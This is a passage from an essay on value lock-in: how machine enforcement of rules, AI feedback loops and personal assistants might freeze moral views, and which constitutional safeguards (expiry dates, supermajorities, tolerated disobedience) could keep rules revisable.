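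Disobedience helps expose a bad law. An offender forces officials to defend the law in public and gives a court a real person's case to decide. People who break the law quietly also produce evidence about whether the forbidden act does harm. Making violations impossible by design prevents all of this. If a machine had blocked every sale of contraceptives in Connecticut, Estelle Griswold couldn't have run the clinic that led to her arrest and court case.

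Courts could make up for part of this loss by letting people challenge a rule once a machine has stopped them from breaking it. A woman who can't buy contraceptives has suffered a more definite harm than the patients in *Poe*, who could buy them at a drugstore. The evidence is harder to replace. If nobody in Connecticut had ever used contraceptives, supporters of the law could have predicted any disaster, and no evidence from the state would have contradicted them. Opponents could still have pointed to other states, but not if a machine had enforced the same rule everywhere.

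Strict enforcement can also speed up reform. In his 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. Connecticut's law supports him to some extent. It survived 86 years partly because well-off couples could ignore it, and legislators might have repealed it quickly if a machine had enforced it against their own families.

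Grant's argument works when the people who suffer under a law have enough votes or influence to change it. It doesn't hold for a small, unpopular minority, or for Iranian women who can't vote out the authorities that enforce compulsory veiling. But when those women go out with their heads uncovered, they show how many of them reject the rule. A machine that made this impossible would make everybody appear to agree. Grant's argument also fails for the God Machine, since people can't resent a rule if they don't notice that it has stopped them.

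### Learning values from the machine

Both routes so far begin with someone deciding to enforce a rule. The American economist Robin Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that MacAskill uses one term for two very different processes, only one of which involves an immortal power taking over the world and preventing any deviation. Values might also become fixed without anyone intending it, if people learn them from systems that learned them from people.

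Suppose a company trains a civility filter on what people found rude in 2026. Children grow up reading the messages it lets through. Ten years later, the company hires some of them to label examples for the next version. They approve of what they are used to, and the company takes this as independent confirmation that the old filter was right. If the filter blocked every message that broke its standard, the labellers will have seen few examples of any other standard.

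Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this kind of loop. Everyone in it is trying to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy observations of their own. They tell an AI system what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI themselves. They therefore count their own opinion twice, become more confident and pass that confidence back to the AI. Lock-in to a false belief is certain when:

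(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Here *N* − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief compared with its own, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. With 100 users, the threshold is reached when both weights are 0.1. If both are 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and beliefs approach the truth. If both are 0.2, the left side is 4 and beliefs settle on something false. Above the threshold, new observations can't correct people's beliefs, because evidence accumulates steadily while the double-counted confidence compounds.

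Having millions of users makes the threshold easy to cross if the AI's trust in each user stays fixed, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI does the same, so that each of a million users gets a millionth of its trust, the left side is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than their own observations. Some people do, but this is a much stronger condition. The model also describes a quantity that has a true value, so applying it to moral values requires a further step that the mathematics doesn't provide.

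Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played an authority that saw all their opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics they tried, opinions converged near one extreme. This is little evidence about human beings unless the simulated people change their minds as real people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with AI agents that had each person's profile and starting opinion and saw the same comments. The agents weren't good at imitating how people revise their beliefs.

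Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those to do with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. The results were mixed:

- Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo.
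- On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model.
- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed a fall in variety linked to new versions, but only two of these falls were statistically significant.

The turning points are the most interesting result, because gradual changes in who uses a chatbot can't easily explain a sudden change in the trend. But something else may have changed on those dates, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. They call the evidence preliminary and want randomised trials. Variety in the topics people raise is also a poor measure of variety in their values, because two people can ask about abortion and hold opposing views on it.

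Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text written by AI. Although the chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values, people who talked to them put more weight on personal interests, relative to their ties to others, than people who only read the text. All three chatbots moved people in much the same direction. The effect had almost disappeared by the next task, which people did without AI, and their values hadn't become detectably more alike.

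That is mildly reassuring about single conversations, but it doesn't show what happens to someone who talks to an assistant every day for ten years. People are also less likely to converge if they keep talking to each other. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed human-AI groups balanced creativity and diversity better.

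### Assistants that remember who we were

A personal assistant could also slow moral change by being loyal to its user. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has an assistant that keeps a record of its user's values. The world changes gradually, and people adapt. But the assistant's record is always somewhat out of date, and its influence pulls its user back towards it. In the simplest version, with one user and steady change, the user's values lag behind the world by:

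(1 + α/λ)/*w* steps

Here *w* is how quickly people learn from the world around them, α is how strongly the assistant pulls them, and λ is how quickly it updates its record. With the model's default settings (*w* = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the lag is 20 steps without an assistant and 40 with one. An assistant that updated five times as fast would cut the lag to 24 steps.

If institutions follow public opinion, the lag slows them too, and people then have less to adapt to. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this "double stagnation". For example, if institutions follow opinion as quickly as people learn from the world, change runs at half its natural speed without assistants and at a third with them.

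These numbers come from assumptions, not from observations of people. The model also assumes that there is a best set of values for current conditions and that people do better by keeping up with it. If a society is becoming crueller, an assistant that reminds its user of what she used to believe may be helping her. Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

Their remedy is an assistant that influences its user less when the user's values no longer fit the world. This requires an estimate of how the user's values should change, and whoever supplies it gains influence over millions of people. They also find that when a developer writes the assistant's values, different communities move towards a single standard, even if they have little contact with each other.

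### What is worth entrenching?

Constitutions already put some values beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. Germany's, written after the Nazi period, forbids any amendment that would affect the principle that human dignity is inviolable. This resembles an irrevocable black list, but Germans can still argue against the principle, break laws that rest on it and campaign to replace the whole constitution. The God Machine would prevent legislators from even deciding to change such a list.

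Entrenchment has also protected terrible rules. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. But this protection was temporary, and Congress banned the trade as soon as it expired.

MacAskill thinks nobody today should be confident enough to fix a full set of values. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress, and he concludes that we shouldn't lock in present Western values either. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his view that if lock-in will happen anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". In practice, this would mean entrenching only things like free speech, fair elections and protection for dissidents, which people need to keep revising everything else.

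The ban on killing and torturing the innocent passes this test fairly well, since a government that can murder its critics can also prevent revision. The white list does much worse, because it would stop later generations from recognising a wrong that its writers missed. A machine that changes legislators' minds fails the test whatever its lists contain. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist change from all but a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

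However, the review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* points out that openness and flexibility are themselves controversial values that later generations may regret, though it still considers keeping options open the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. A devout community that wants its grandchildren to keep its faith will see a permanently exploratory society as locking in somebody else's values. One can reply that such a society lets the community keep teaching its faith, whereas a society locked into one faith wouldn't let others leave. This reply is sound, but it will persuade only people who already think that leaving should be possible.

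Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* argues that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep a society diverse. This is a useful correction, because the same camera network is far easier to remove in a country with independent courts and local elections than in one without them.

### Expiry dates, supermajorities and disobedience

A society that enforces its rules with machines can keep those rules open to revision in several ways, each with a different weakness.

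| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A rule ends unless an assembly renews it | Renewal becomes a habit, or a good rule lapses |
| Supermajority | A change needs, say, two-thirds of the votes | It protects bad rules as firmly as good ones |
| Tolerated disobedience | People can break the rule and accept a limited penalty | Victims bear the cost, and people disobey good rules too |

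An expiry date requires a rule's defenders to get it renewed. If rules expire every ten years, and assemblies renew good ones 95% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time, good rules will last 200 years on average and bad ones 25. But in practice, renewal may be far less selective. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent.

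Whether a supermajority helps depends on which decision requires it. If switching a machine on takes two-thirds of the votes and switching it off takes a bare majority, people are less likely to install it in a brief panic and can more easily undo a mistake. This rule suits machines that restrict people, such as one that enforces a dress code. It would be dangerous for a machine that protects a hated minority from murder, because a bare majority could leave that minority defenceless. Switching that machine off should take more votes than switching it on.

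Germany's Enabling Act had both safeguards. It needed a two-thirds majority, which the government got by intimidation, and it was due to expire in 1937, when a parliament made up only of Nazis and deputies sitting as their guests renewed it. Neither safeguard works when legislators are no longer free to vote no.

Tolerated disobedience doesn't depend on a parliament, so it can survive when the other two fail. It also makes room for conscience, which MacAskill neglects, according to Crooked Timber. But people disobey for bad reasons too, and tolerating disobedience will make it easier to resist just rules as well as unjust ones. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court by sending soldiers to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock.

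How much disobedience a society can tolerate depends on who gets hurt. European drivers can already override their speed warnings, and a service can let people send a rude message after a prompt and accept the consequences. Letting people disobey a murder blocker would mean tolerating murders, so the main safeguards would have to be expiry dates and courts that hear anyone the blocker has stopped. Persson and Savulescu's irrevocable lists would rule out both, because the machine would change the mind of any member who was about to let an entry lapse.
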